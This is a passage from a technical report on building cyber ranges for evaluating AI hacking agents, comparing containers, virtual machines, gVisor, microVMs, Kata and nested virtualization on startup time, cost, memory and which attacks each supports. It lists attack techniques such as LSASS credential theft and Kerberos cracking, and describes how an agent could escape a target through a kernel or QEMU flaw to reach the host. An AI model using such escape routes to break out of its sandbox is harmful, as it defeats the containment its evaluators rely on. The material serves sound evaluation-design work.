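A single trial is weak evidence, because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In one trial by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 attacked a vulnerable message server with a standard exploit tool and failed. In another, it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine. The researchers ran six models three times on each of eight ranges, at three levels of hints, for a total of 432 trials, or about 655 hours of attacks at the average times they report. The choice between containers and virtual machines largely determines how much preparation time a study of this size needs and how many trials one server can run at once.

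### What "startup time" includes

Comparisons of containers and VMs often lump together several delays:

- **Building** installs the operating system and software from scratch and plants the weaknesses.
- **Cloning** makes a fresh copy of a finished machine.
- **Booting** loads a kernel and starts the background services. Containers skip this.
- **Readiness** is the wait until the services work properly.
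- **Resetting** removes whatever the previous agent changed.

An evaluator can build a range once and reuse it for many trials, but every trial involves some of the other delays. Comparing the start of a ready-made container with the installation of a new VM greatly exaggerates the difference in startup time.

*Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) lists conditions that affect start times, including whether the image is already on the server and which services start with the system. A container that starts in under a second from a stored image may take minutes if the server has to download the image first.

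Jiang and colleagues took an average of 16.2 minutes to start a newly generated container range and run a complete attack on it for the first time. The attack probably took most of that time. They did not record the hardware, so another team cannot use the figure to predict its own times.

### Measured start times

*Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) repeated each of its tests 50 times on three systems. On a Microsoft Azure server with a solid-state disk, starting a container took 568 milliseconds, of which creating the namespaces that isolate it took only 8–10. Docker Desktop, which runs containers inside a small VM, took 2.69 times as long to start a container as Docker running directly on Linux.

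A range needs many machines, and the software that manages them adds its own delays. Chouliaras (2023), in *A novel autonomous container-based platform for cybersecurity training and research*, measured how long a university's cyber range took to start up to ten containers or VMs:

| Machines | Containers: time | Containers: memory | VMs: time | VMs: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 s | 40 MB | 17 s | 222 MB |
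| 2 | 9 s | 40 MB | 25 s | 443 MB |
| 4 | 16 s | 78 MB | 41 s | 1,953 MB |
| 8 | 16 s | 90 MB | 54 s | 4,871 MB |
| 10 | 16 s | 93 MB | 77 s | 6,269 MB |

For ten machines, containers took 79% less time and nearly 99% less memory than VMs. Ten VMs took less than five times as long as one, which does not support Chouliaras's description of the growth for VMs as exponential.

Each VM had only one virtual processor, 512 MB of memory and 1 GB of disk, so real servers would usually take longer to boot. But the range's management platform also ran inside a VM, which may have slowed the test VMs. The times are therefore a rough guide for small Linux machines.

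They are of little use for estimating how long Windows domain controllers take to start, because domain controllers have far more to load. Happe and Cito report that installing GOAD takes two to three hours, but they give no separate boot or reset time. An evaluator planning a Windows study should therefore measure boot and reset times on the intended hardware.

### Waiting for services

A machine can finish booting well before its services are ready to be attacked. For example, a web application may still be connecting to its database. If the trial starts too early, the agent may find a port closed and skip the machine for the rest of the trial. Waiting until every target responds, as Liu and colleagues do, usually prevents this.

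Windows domains need a more careful readiness check. Member servers depend on a domain controller for logins and usually for name lookup, so they may be running but unusable until it is ready. An open port on the domain controller does not prove that logins work, so a better test is to log in to each member server with an ordinary domain account.

Some attacks also depend on activity that takes time to begin. GOAD's simulated users log in only at intervals, so an agent that listens for passwords may capture none at first. The delay matters little in a two-hour trial but could affect a much shorter one.

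### Resetting a range

Resetting a container takes about as long as starting it, because the evaluator replaces it with a new one from the same image.

Volumes keep their data when a container is replaced, so a designer who puts a busy database in one has to restore the volume's original contents after each trial. Designers may still want volumes for speed. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* found that writing to a container's own layer could be up to a hundred times slower than writing to a volume on a solid-state disk.

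For VMs, the main choice is between restoring a snapshot and cloning a template. Ludus is an open-source tool that deploys ranges on Proxmox. Its *Game of Active Directory (GOAD)* gives a single command that saves a clean snapshot of the range's VMs after installation.

Ludus can also automate the reset with its testing mode, which saves a snapshot of each VM at the start of a session and restores it at the end (Palmer and Chen, *Automating GOAD and Live Malware Labs*). Their example configuration turns this off for the Kali machine, which may suit a human tester who wants to keep notes and tools. But an evaluator who copied this configuration would leave one agent's files for the next agent to find.

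Some snapshots save only the disk, so the VM has to boot after each restore. Others also save memory, so the VM resumes with its services already running. Memory snapshots of GOAD's five targets could take up to 20 GB of extra disk space. They usually make resets faster, but a resumed machine's clock may briefly show the time of the snapshot. By default, Kerberos rejects logins when two machines' clocks differ by more than five minutes, so an evaluator should synchronise the clocks before the trial begins.

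The evaluator should also restore all the machines in a domain to the same point in time. A member server and its domain controller each store the server's computer account password, which Windows changes regularly. If the evaluator restores only one of the two machines, the passwords may no longer match, and domain logins to the server can fail. An agent might then spend part of its trial on a fault that the designers did not intend.

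### Memory and disk space

Containers share a kernel and image layers, so one server can hold many of them. In *Sandboxing the Cyberspace for Cybersecurity Education and Learning*, Karagiannis, Magkos and colleagues ran ten copies of WebGoat, a deliberately vulnerable web application. The ten copies used 931 MB of memory as containers and 12 GB as VMs. Containers after the first needed no additional disk space until their files changed.

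Each VM loads its own kernel and services and fills spare memory with copies of recently used files, so it may use nearly all its assigned memory even when its programs need much less. Windows also needs more memory than a small Linux server. Karagiannis and colleagues found no way to run Windows hosts directly as containers and concluded that running many Windows hosts would remain expensive.

Published requirements for GOAD differ because they count different things:

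| Source | Memory | Disk | What the figures include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happe and Cito, targets only | 20 GB | 103 GB | Five Windows VMs |
| Happe and Cito, whole set-up | At least 48 GB | About 190 GB | Targets and a Kali VM |
| Orange Cyberdefense | At least 24 GB | About 115 GB | The lab and the Windows images for building it |

Happe and Cito gave their Kali VM 16 GB of memory, and its disk grew to about 80 GB over several runs. The targets and Kali together had 36 GB of memory, which leaves 12 GB of the 48 GB minimum for the host's own software, though they recommend about 64 GB elsewhere in the same report. Orange Cyberdefense notes that snapshots need more disk space. It also offers GOAD-Light, which needs at least 20 GB of memory and, according to *GOAD (Game Of Active Directory)*, has three VMs and two domains instead of five VMs and three domains. The smaller version saves little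 memory and removes some attack routes between domains.

### Ways to fit more virtual machines on a host

Several techniques let VMs share disk space or memory, much as containers do.

**Thin provisioning** gives a VM a virtual disk that takes up space only as the VM fills it. GOAD's five VMs each have a 60 GB disk, 300 GB in total, but occupied only 103 GB in Happe and Cito's tests. According to NetApp, the qcow2 disk format provides both thin provisioning and snapshots on Proxmox.

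**Copy-on-write disks** let several VMs read from one base disk. The hypervisor writes each VM's changes to a separate file and leaves the base disk unchanged. A container's writable layer works similarly.

**Linked clones** are VMs that share a base disk and store only their own changes. The hypervisor can create one in seconds because it does not copy the base. Linux Victoria (2025), a Linux user group, uses them as disposable desktops. Each user clones a template, experiments and then deletes the clone. An evaluator could do the same for every trial. Five full copies of GOAD's targets would need about 515 GB of disk, while five sets of linked clones would need about 103 GB plus whatever the agents and Windows itself changed. The copies would also have the same names and addresses, so each set would need its own isolated network.

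**Memory deduplication** finds identical blocks in the memory of different VMs and keeps a single copy. If a VM changes a shared block, the host gives that VM its own copy. GOAD's machines run much of the same Windows code, so the savings could be substantial. However, the search uses processor time, and the savings shrink as the machines' contents diverge. If an evaluator relies on these savings to fit another range on the host, the host may run out of memory during a trial.

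**Ballooning** reclaims memory that a VM is not using. A driver inside the VM claims the idle memory, and the host gives it to another VM. NetApp describes this feature on Proxmox for Linux VMs. Windows guests need an extra driver. A target that suddenly gets busy may slow down until it gets its memory back.

Linked clones and copy-on-write disks can make VM resets nearly as convenient as container resets, but they do not reduce the memory that running VMs need, which is usually the limiting resource for GOAD.

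### How many ranges fit on one server

Liu and colleagues used a server with 64 processor threads, 247 GiB of memory and a 2 TB disk. If each range, consisting of a copy of GOAD and its attacking machines, used 48 GB of memory, the server could run five at once. Its disk would hold ten full copies, so memory would be the limit, and linked clones would save time without allowing more ranges.

The processor sets a similar limit. In Palmer and Chen's example, each Windows VM has two virtual processors and Kali has four, for a total of 14 per copy of GOAD. Five copies would have 70 virtual processors, more than the server's 64 threads. This is usually acceptable because hypervisors can share threads among VMs, and many targets are idle while the agent waits for the model's next command.

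Palmer and Chen give Kali only 8 GB of memory, which reduces the range to 28 GB. Eight copies would then fit in memory, but they would have 112 virtual processors in total. The copies might run well during quiet periods but badly when several agents crack passwords at once.

Estimating how many container ranges would fit is harder because their memory use depends almost entirely on the applications. If each range had twenty targets that used 500 MB each, the server's memory would hold about 24 ranges. Each range would then have fewer than three processor threads, which may be too few if the targets include large Java applications or if agents scan them heavily.

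Overloading a server can also distort scores. In a trial with a two-hour limit, an agent can run fewer commands if its targets respond slowly. If an evaluator tests one model on a lightly loaded server and another on an overloaded one, part of the difference in their scores may come from the server. Running the same number of ranges at once for every model makes the comparison fairer.

### The cost of a trial

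The cost of one trial is approximately:

**Cost per trial = (start time + run time + reset time) × hourly host price ÷ ranges per host + model cost**

Times are in hours, and the start time includes the wait until the range is ready. The number of ranges per host is the server's memory divided by the memory one range needs, or the same ratio for processors, whichever is smaller. If the evaluator rebuilds the range after each trial, the build time replaces the reset time.

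Host prices depend on the provider, region and discounts. *Getting Started*, from MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations programme for testing security products, gives cost estimates for two of the programme's 2024 ranges on Amazon's cloud. The estimate for one is about $2,500 a month if it runs continuously, or $3.40 an hour. The estimate for the other is $6,000–10,000 a month, or about $8–14 an hour. These estimates are two years old and cover whole ranges of separately rented machines, so they give only a sense of scale.

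Thirty trials of two hours each on GOAD, as in Happe and Cito's 2025 study, take 60 hours, and rebuilding the network after each trial adds 60–90 hours. If a server like the one Liu and colleagues used costs $4 an hour, the trials would cost $240 and the rebuilds $240–360.

With five copies on the server and an average rebuild of two and a half hours, each trial costs:

(2 + 2.5) × $4 ÷ 5 = $3.60

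Assuming that restoring a snapshot and waiting for the domain to work takes ten minutes, the cost falls to about $1.73. A half-hour reset would raise it only to $2.00.

Snapshots save much more time than money. Thirty trials on a single copy of GOAD take 120–150 hours if it is rebuilt for each trial. Restoring a snapshot in ten minutes instead reduces the total to 65 hours after the initial installation. Five copies run in parallel with the same resets would finish in about 13 hours.

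Someone also has to notice when a rebuild fails. Happe and Cito switched hypervisors because of stability problems, and Ludus's guide includes a manual fix for an installation error. An hour of an engineer's time would probably cost more than running the server for a day.

### When the host costs more than the model

In Happe and Cito's 2025 study, a two-hour trial cost an average of $23.28 with o1 and GPT-4o, about $4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20 cents with DeepSeek-V3. These models are old, but their prices vary enough to be useful. The table compares those prices with the cost of the host at $4 an hour. The hypothetical container range takes a minute to start and reset, and twenty copies of it fit on the server.

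| Range | Host cost per two-hour trial | Host's share with a $23.28 model | With a $4 model | With a 20-cent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAD, rebuilt each time | $3.60 | 13% | 47% | 95% |
| GOAD, ten-minute reset | $1.73 | 7% | 30% | 90% |
| Containers | $0.40 | 2% | 9% | 67% |

Choosing containers to save on hosting makes little sense with an expensive model. Moving from GOAD with snapshots to the container range would save $1.33 on a trial that costs about $25, but it would remove every attack that needs a Windows domain. With a cheap model, the same change would cut the total cost by more than two-thirds. Hosting costs also matter more to a team that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware and counts only the additional cost of each trial.

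These results can change if the server is underused. If the evaluator rents the whole server for a single copy of GOAD, each trial with a ten-minute reset costs $8.67 instead of $1.73, so a smaller server would be the better choice. Leaving a range switched on between trials can be even more expensive. At $2,500 a month, a range that hosts only 60 hours of attacks costs about $42 per hour of use.

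Cloud providers usually charge for each VM separately, so the cost of a range depends on the hourly prices of its VMs, not on how many ranges share a host. GOAD's Azure version is billed this way. According to Orange Cyberdefense, that version's stop command takes a long time and ends the charges for running the VMs but not for storage. Stopping the range between studies saves money, but stopping it for a few minutes between trials may not be worth the delay.

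### Windows licences

When GOAD's 180-day Windows licences run out, users must enter a new licence on each server or rebuild the lab, according to *GOAD (Game Of Active Directory)*. Restoring a snapshot does not give an evaluator another 180 days, because the licence period began before the snapshot was taken. The licences in a January snapshot will normally have expired by July, even if the evaluator has run few trials from it.

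Rebuilding twice a year adds only a few hours of work, but the new network may differ from the old one if Microsoft has since withdrawn a program, as it did with one of GOAD's database tools. Such changes could affect a comparison between a model tested in spring and another tested in autumn. A team can reduce this risk by buying licences or by rerunning an earlier model on the rebuilt network.

A container range made from open-source software has no such expiry date. Its builder can store the images and start the same versions years later, although the host's kernel will probably have changed by then.

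### Thousands of attempts for training

An evaluation may need dozens or hundreds of trials, but training an agent can take thousands. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training software adjusts it according to its scores. If each round of training waits for a batch of attempts to finish, slow resets delay training and leave expensive AI chips idle.

Jiang and colleagues recorded 5,740 attacks on their container ranges, partly to provide material for training future agents. Preparing a Windows network that many times would be a large undertaking. On a server with five copies of GOAD, the preparation alone would take:

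| Method | Preparation for 5,740 attempts |
|---|---|
| Rebuilding in two to three hours | 96–144 days |
| Restoring snapshots in ten minutes | 8 days |

If each attempt lasted an hour, the attacks would take another 48 days on the same server. With snapshots, preparation would add about a sixth to that time, while rebuilding would at least triple it. More servers would shorten the wait, and microVMs could too for targets that do not need Windows.

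Training agents on containers and saving Windows ranges for the final test costs less, but the agents would get no practice with techniques such as stealing credentials from Windows memory. A low score on the Windows test might then reflect the choice of training ranges more than a limit of the model.

A large training run also needs a margin for technical failures. Jiang and colleagues discarded 73 of their 5,740 recordings, or 1.3%, because the range failed to start or stopped working during the attack.

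## MicroVMs, nested virtual machines and mixed ranges

Several designs fall between an ordinary container and a full virtual machine. Most come from cloud companies, which wanted to run strangers' programs cheaply on shared servers without letting one customer reach another. Range designers can use the same software, but they also need it to give an intruder something realistic to attack, which even a design that protects the host very well may not do.

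### gVisor

gVisor runs each container on a substitute kernel, which is itself an ordinary program on the host. gVisor's introduction for security researchers explains that this program, the Sentry, intercepts every system call from the container and answers it with its own code. The developers rewrote Linux's file systems, networking, memory management and process management from scratch in the programming language Go. When a program in the container asks for its process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own list, and the host's kernel takes no part.

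Some requests need the host's help. For these, the Sentry makes its own system calls, and a strict filter limits which ones it can make. To reach the host, an intruder would have to break the Sentry and then the host's kernel, which share no code. gVisor's *Security Model* gives Dirty COW as an example of a kernel exploit the design is meant to contain.

This protection makes a gVisor container a poor target for privilege escalation. An exploit for a Linux kernel flaw fails because the flawed Linux code isn't there. Finding a bug in the Sentry would be weak evidence that an agent could attack ordinary Linux servers. gVisor also reports a made-up kernel version and writes jokes such as "Committing treasure map to memory" to the kernel log, so an agent that reads the log can tell that it is in gVisor.

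gVisor does let a designer relax a container's restrictions more safely. Extra capabilities give root power only over the sandbox's own virtual resources, whereas in an ordinary Docker container they can expose the host.

Some software will not work, because gVisor implements only commonly used kernel functions. It omits specialised features, including some that programs reach through raw sockets or extended file attributes. Port scanners often use raw sockets, and Samba normally keeps Windows file permissions in extended attributes, so a designer should test port scanners and Samba on gVisor before relying on them. gVisor also runs only Linux programs, so it cannot run Windows.

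gVisor's *Production guide* warns that databases and other programs that constantly use the disk or network will slow down, while programs that mostly calculate will not. A range full of databases could therefore respond more slowly on gVisor than on plain Docker, which matters when trials have a time limit.

### Firecracker and other microVMs

A microVM keeps the separate kernel of a virtual machine but drops most of the emulated hardware. The best-known program for running microVMs is Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services wrote to run customers' code. A Firecracker VM has a network card, a disk and a keyboard controller used only to reset the machine. Firecracker loads the kernel directly, without a BIOS, the firmware that starts an ordinary computer.

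Like a full VM, a microVM target can run an old Linux kernel with a known flaw for the agent to exploit. But the agent can't attack drivers for hardware the microVM lacks, such as USB or graphics devices, and there is no boot loader to tamper with.

Published start times differ mainly because they measure different things. AWS's launch figure from 2018, under 125 milliseconds, is for booting a VM of the default size on a large physical server. *Nanvix*, a 2026 paper about a competing system, measured the time from sending a web request to receiving the reply, which includes setting up the network and starting the application. *Nanvix* (2026) repeated each start 1,000 times:

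| System | Median time to first reply | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Linux process | 3 ms | 19 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 1,186 ms |
| Firecracker, booted from scratch | 1,055 ms | 1,098 ms |
| Cloud Hypervisor, booted from scratch | 1,048 ms | 1,070 ms |
| Firecracker, restored from a snapshot | 69 ms | 84 ms |
| Cloud Hypervisor, restored from a snapshot | 41 ms | 118 ms |

The *Nanvix* measurement is the more useful one for ranges, because a target isn't ready until its services reply. It also suggests that evaluators who need many microVMs should restore them from snapshots. But these figures can't be compared with the 568 milliseconds reported earlier for a Docker container, because gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes most of the start time under Docker to Docker itself.

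Northflank, a hosting company, gives Firecracker's memory overhead as less than 5 MiB per microVM, but the guest's kernel and programs also need memory. According to slides from AWS (2020), the smallest function on its Lambda service had 128 MB of memory, and one server with 384 GB was meant to hold thousands of functions. A range target that runs a database or a Java application needs far more than 128 MB, so the application's memory use would usually determine how many targets fit on a server.

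Firecracker can run Linux and OSv, a small operating system for single applications, but not Windows. Cloud Hypervisor, a similar program with more virtual devices, also runs Windows 10 and Windows Server 2019, according to Northflank. Dos Santos used Server 2019 for GOAD, so a Windows domain on Cloud Hypervisor looks feasible. It would probably save little start time or memory, though, because Windows itself accounts for most of both.

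### Kata Containers

Kata Containers runs each Kubernetes pod's containers inside a small VM, so an operator can keep using container images and Kubernetes. It supports four programs for running these VMs, including Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, and recommends its own, Dragonball, for most users. Firecracker is the most limited of the four because it cannot share files with the host or add devices to a running VM.

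Containers in the same pod share a kernel, so a designer who wants separate kernels has to put each target in its own pod. If one target needs a vulnerable kernel and the rest need patched ones, the designer also has to give that target a different kernel file.

Inside the VM, the usual container restrictions on root still apply, but the designer can lift them with less risk, because an agent that abuses the extra privileges reaches only the small VM's kernel. This makes it more practical to include a target that runs its own Docker service, which is awkward to build safely in a plain container. Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for isolating AI agents, recommends Kata for highly untrusted code.

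Kata adds a fixed amount of memory to every pod. In the Firecracker example in Kubernetes' *Pod Overhead*, the VM and its operating system take about 120 MiB. On Azure's Kubernetes service, the default is 512 MiB, although Microsoft shows how to set it to 120 MiB for small workloads. Twenty targets would need about 2.3 GiB extra at the lower setting and 10 GiB at the default.

Kata always boots a Linux kernel in the VM. It therefore can't run Windows containers, even with Cloud Hypervisor underneath.

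### System containers

A system container, such as one made with LXC, starts an init system and the usual background services, which a typical Docker container does not. The designer therefore gets something close to a small Linux server without adding each service by hand.

LXC fixes most of the emptiness of Docker targets, but the container still shares its host's kernel, so LXC solves none of the problems with kernel exploits and cannot run Windows.

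Proxmox can run LXC containers beside full VMs, and Kali Linux's *Kali inside Proxmox (Guest VM)* covers both methods. LXC is therefore convenient for adding Linux servers to a network of Windows VMs. But an LXC container placed directly on Proxmox uses the Proxmox server's kernel, and an agent that exploited this kernel could take control of every VM on the server. Running the LXC containers inside a separate Linux VM avoids this risk but uses slightly more memory.

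### A Windows VM inside a container

Agent Sandbox's *Windows Sandbox Example* starts a Linux container that runs QEMU, a program that emulates a computer's hardware. QEMU uses KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, to boot Windows at close to normal speed. The designer can choose Windows 10, Windows 11 or Windows Server 2022.

The container is useful for packaging but doesn't save resources as containers usually do. Each copy needs at least two processor cores and 4 GiB of memory, and Agent Sandbox recommends four cores and 8 GiB. The Windows disk is 64 GiB. The first start downloads and installs Windows, which takes 10–30 minutes, and later starts are faster because the disk persists.

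Because the Windows disk persists, restarting the container leaves the intruder's files in place. Deleting the sandbox removes Windows altogether. To reset the target quickly and cleanly between trials, an evaluator needs a saved copy of the disk with Windows installed.

The example provides a Windows desktop, so building a domain would take more work. The three ports it lists are for viewing that desktop, but a domain controller also needs to receive Kerberos requests, name lookups and file-sharing traffic. With suitable networking, a Server 2022 machine of this kind should run Active Directory.

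The isolation is weaker than it looks because the container must run in privileged mode, which grants every capability, to give QEMU direct access to the host's virtualization and network devices. An agent that escaped Windows through a flaw in QEMU would be in a container with almost no restrictions.

### KubeVirt

KubeVirt is a more thorough way to run VMs under Kubernetes. It runs the software that manages each VM in a separate pod. Red Hat, which sells a product based on KubeVirt, runs these pods without root privileges, so an agent that escaped from the VM would face another set of restrictions.

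KubeVirt can also run Windows. The documentation for Cozystack, a cloud platform built on KubeVirt, includes instructions for installing Windows from an ordinary installation disk, with a second disk of drivers for the virtual hardware. A designer could install Windows Server this way and set up a domain as on any other VM.

KubeVirt would let a designer describe containers and VMs in the same configuration files and start them together. This answers one of Ghanem's objections to Kubernetes, the difficulty of hosting systems other than Linux, though the limits of Kubernetes network policies remain.

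Techzine's *KubeVirt focuses on multi-hypervisor support* (2026) reports that KubeVirt 1.8 can work with hypervisors other than KVM. The next release, version 1.9.0, adds an experimental option to emulate a different processor type, so a server with Intel or AMD chips could run a target built for ARM. Emulation is much slower than normal virtualization, but it might suit a small network device.

### Nested virtualization

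Many evaluators rent cloud servers, which are usually VMs. To run their own VMs inside a rented VM, they need nested virtualization. Cloud companies call the provider's physical machine and hypervisor level 0, the rented VM level 1, and a VM inside it level 2. In a nested range, the targets are at level 2.

Most of a target's instructions run directly on the processor at every level of nesting. Delays occur when the target does something that a hypervisor must handle, such as using a virtual device. On a physical server, control passes from the target to the range's hypervisor and back. In a nested set-up, control goes first to the provider's hypervisor, which passes it to the range's hypervisor. The provider's hypervisor must then also handle some of the range hypervisor's own actions.

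Google Cloud warns of a slowdown of 10% or more for programs that mostly use the processor, and possibly a larger one for programs that mostly use the disk or network. Password guessing on the attacking machine should therefore slow down less than a busy file server.

Nested virtualization used to be much less dependable. In 2022, a developer of Cockpit, a tool for managing Linux servers, tried running the project's VM-based tests on Google Cloud. Tests that took 35–45 minutes on a laptop took more than two hours there, with 15 failures. *Revisiting Google Cloud Performance for KVM-based CI* (2026) describes a second attempt, in February 2026, in which the crashes did not recur. One set of tests took 2 minutes 52 seconds on a rented eight-processor machine and 5 minutes 18 seconds on a laptop from 2020. The rented machine had a newer processor, so these times do not show how much nesting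 slows the tests.

The three largest cloud providers now all offer nested virtualization on some ordinary instances, the VMs that customers rent by the hour:

| Provider | Examples of supported machines | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Intel-based M7i, C7i, R7i, M8i, C8i and R8i | Only KVM and Hyper-V as the inner hypervisor |
| Google Cloud | Intel-based machines other than E2, and AMD-based N4D | Only KVM, and customers must supply their own Windows licences |
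| Azure | Dsv6 | Depends on the machine series |

AWS was the last to offer nested virtualization. InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Nested Virtualization on EC2 Instances* (2026) says users had long awaited the feature. Until then, they had to rent bare-metal instances, which are physical servers without the provider's hypervisor. AWS's *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances* says there is no extra charge, but suggests considering bare metal for work that is sensitive to delays. Microsoft lists nested virtualization among the features of Azure's Dsv6 machines.

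Containers on a rented machine that supports nesting may still lack access to KVM, which the Windows container and KubeVirt both need to run at a useful speed. The Cockpit developer found that three of Google's higher-level services, including its managed Kubernetes service, did not give containers this access, so an evaluator would have to manage the rented VMs directly.

Nesting should let an evaluator rent cloud hardware for a Windows range and still include attacks on the local network segment. One such attack, sending false answers to Windows name requests, fails when GOAD's machines are separate instances on Azure or AWS. It should work between nested VMs because they connect to a virtual switch inside the rented machine.

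Nested virtualization can also interfere with Credential Guard, which uses a hypervisor inside Windows to keep passwords and hashes away from an intruder who can read LSASS. When a customer enables nested virtualization on a Windows instance, AWS automatically switches off the feature that Credential Guard relies on. If that instance were itself a target, its credentials would be easier to steal. On a target at level 2, Credential Guard would need another layer of virtualization, so a designer should check that it is running before crediting an agent with bypassing it.

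### AISI's hypervisor build

AISI avoids most of these complications by using large physical servers. According to Ghanem in February 2025, AISI installs a hypervisor on each server and creates the range's machines as VMs. The team was then exploring Proxmox and Vagrant and had gone furthest with Proxmox.

VMs on a hypervisor that runs directly on the hardware are only one layer deep, although Ghanem called this nested virtualization. They don't have the speed penalty that Google describes. The range would be nested in the strict sense if AISI installed Proxmox on an ordinary cloud VM.

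The main attraction was that AISI could choose nearly any operating system and network layout, and could run unpatched commercial software fairly safely. Ghanem also said it might be possible to emulate industrial control equipment, so that evaluators could check whether an agent had affected a physical process rather than only found a file. In AISI's ranges at the time, the agent started with a foothold, because there are many ways to get one and AISI was more interested in what a model could do next.

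Published descriptions of AISI's results give less detail about the machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes The Last Ones as running in a "virtualised environment" with Kali Linux tools. The design suits a government institute with its own infrastructure team. A smaller group may prefer to rent a server only for the days it runs trials.

### A mixed office network

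A range can also use VMs only where the attacks require them. An office network of 20 hosts, for example, might have two Windows domain controllers, three Windows workstations and fifteen Linux hosts running services such as a website, a mail server, a wiki and several databases. Each domain controller runs its own domain, and the two domains trust each other. Evaluations of AI agents already use networks of this size. The agents in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) attacked a simulated technology company with about 20 hosts, seven network segments, a mail system and an Active Directory domain with 22 users. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) used the same network.

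In the mixed version, a hypervisor runs six VMs. Five are the Windows machines, and the sixth is a Linux VM that runs all fifteen services in Docker containers. This keeps the containers off the physical server's kernel.

#### Memory

Four assumptions are enough for a rough estimate:

- A Windows VM needs 4 GB. GOAD's five targets use 20 GB in total, and 4 GiB is the minimum in Agent Sandbox's example.
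- A small Linux VM needs 1 GB, the amount in NSRC's *Proxmox VM lab*, a training exercise for network engineers.
- The same Linux service in a container needs 0.5 GB.
- The Linux VM that holds the containers needs 0.5 GB for its own kernel and services.

The version made only of containers replaces the domain controllers with Samba and the workstations with Linux desktops. The totals do not include the attacking machine:

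| Version | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| All VMs | 5 × 4 GB + 15 × 1 GB | 35 GB |
| Mixed | 5 × 4 GB + 15 × 0.5 GB + 0.5 GB | 28 GB |
| All containers | 20 × 0.5 GB | 10 GB |

The mixed version uses only a fifth less memory than the all-VM version, because the five Windows machines account for most of it. With about 10 GB set aside for the host, the 247 GiB server that Liu and colleagues used would fit six all-VM copies, eight mixed copies or 23 container copies. It might run out of processor time before memory.

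At $4 an hour and with ten-minute resets, the cost formula gives $1.44 per two-hour trial for the all-VM version and $1.08 for the mixed one. A saving of 36 cents is unlikely to justify the work of building a more complicated range. Mixing makes more sense when Linux machines greatly outnumber Windows ones. With sixty Linux services, the all-VM version would need 80 GB and the mixed one about 50 GB. A designer who wants to surround a Windows domain with dozens of decoys, like those of Liu and colleagues, could run them as containers to save memory.

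Kata would give each Linux service its own kernel. With 120 MiB of overhead per service, total memory would rise to about 29 GB. With Azure's default of 512 MiB, it would reach 35 GB, which is no improvement on ordinary VMs.

#### Attacks

| Attack | All containers | Mixed | All VMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web application flaws and stolen passwords | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guessing passwords from Kerberos tickets | Against Samba | Yes | Yes |
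| Reading credentials from LSASS | No | Yes | Yes |
| Certificate abuse | No | Yes, with Certificate Services installed | Yes, with Certificate Services installed |
| Movement between Windows domains | Between Samba domains only | Yes | Yes |
| False answers to Windows name requests | No | Yes, on a local virtual switch | Yes, on a local virtual switch |
| Kernel exploit on one Linux server | No, the kernel is shared | No, the kernel is shared | Yes |
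| Disabling a security sensor on the target | No | On Windows machines | On all machines |

The mixed version keeps all the Windows attacks and mainly loses attacks on individual Linux kernels. A designer can restore one of these attacks by moving a single service from its container to its own VM with an unpatched kernel. This adds about 0.5 GB.

An agent that exploits the container VM's kernel gains access to all the remaining services at once. The evaluator should not count each of those services as a separate success. Keeping the kernel fully patched makes such an exploit less likely.

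#### Joining the two halves

The containers and the Windows machines have to look like parts of one company. By default, Docker translates the containers' addresses, so the Windows logs would record all fifteen services as one machine. Docker can instead attach containers directly to the VM's network, each with its own address, if the hypervisor's virtual switch accepts several addresses from one network card.

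The services also need to use the domain for authentication. A wiki that accepts employees' domain passwords, or a database that logs in with a service account, gives the agent a path from Linux to Windows. The Linux service may store the account's key in a file, and an agent that finds the file can log in to the domain as that account.

These links complicate resets because the keys stored in the container images must match those in the restored domains. After a full rebuild of the Windows machines, the old keys may no longer work, and the designer would have to generate new ones. Logging in to each service with a test account before every trial would reveal any mismatch.

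### Which designs AI ranges use

Published AI ranges mostly use plain containers or full VMs. The ranges of Liu and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues use containers. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) also includes ten Docker-based ranges with 14 challenges. Several of these came from VulnHub, a site that distributes vulnerable VMs. One involves raising privileges through sudo and another through a setuid program, and both techniques can work without a separate kernel. AISI's ranges and the GOAD studies use full VMs.

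Some evaluations, such as *PentestJudge* and the exploit tests by Wang and colleagues, use both containers and VMs, but not in the same target network.

gVisor and microVMs appear in AI work mainly as ways to confine an agent or the code it writes. Using them to host the machines under attack remains a proposal, as do KubeVirt ranges and the mixed office network. The table gives memory for a single machine unless it says otherwise, and the LXC start time is an estimate.

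| Design | Own kernel | Windows | Windows domain | Startup | Density | Use for AI targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker container on Linux | No | No | Samba only | About 0.6 s | Highest | Published |
| gVisor | A substitute for Linux | No | Samba, if it works | About 0.2 s to first reply | Slightly below Docker | Proposed |
| LXC | No | No | Samba only | A few seconds | Slightly below Docker | Proposed |
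| Firecracker | Yes | No | Samba only | About 1 s, or 0.07 s from a snapshot | High | Proposed |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Yes | Windows 10 and Server 2019 | Should work | About 1 s for Linux, longer for Windows | High for Linux | Proposed |
| Kata Containers | One per pod | No | Samba only | Similar to a microVM | 120–512 MiB extra per pod | Proposed |
| Windows VM in a container | Yes | Yes | Should work with extra networking | 10–30 minutes the first time | At least 4 GiB | Proposed |
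| KubeVirt | Yes | Yes | Should work | Similar to a full VM | Similar to a full VM | Proposed |
| Full VM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seconds to minutes | About 1 GB for Linux, 4 GB for Windows | Published |
| Mixed range | For VMs only | Yes | Yes | As slow as its Windows machines | 28 GB for 20 hosts | Proposed |

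## Published AI results obtained on containers

Evaluators have published container results for suites of separate challenges, which give the agent one target at a time, and for ranges, where it must move from machine to machine. Leading models solve nearly all the challenges in the best-known suites. In the two large range benchmarks from 2026, even the best systems failed most tasks without hints.

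### Single-target suites

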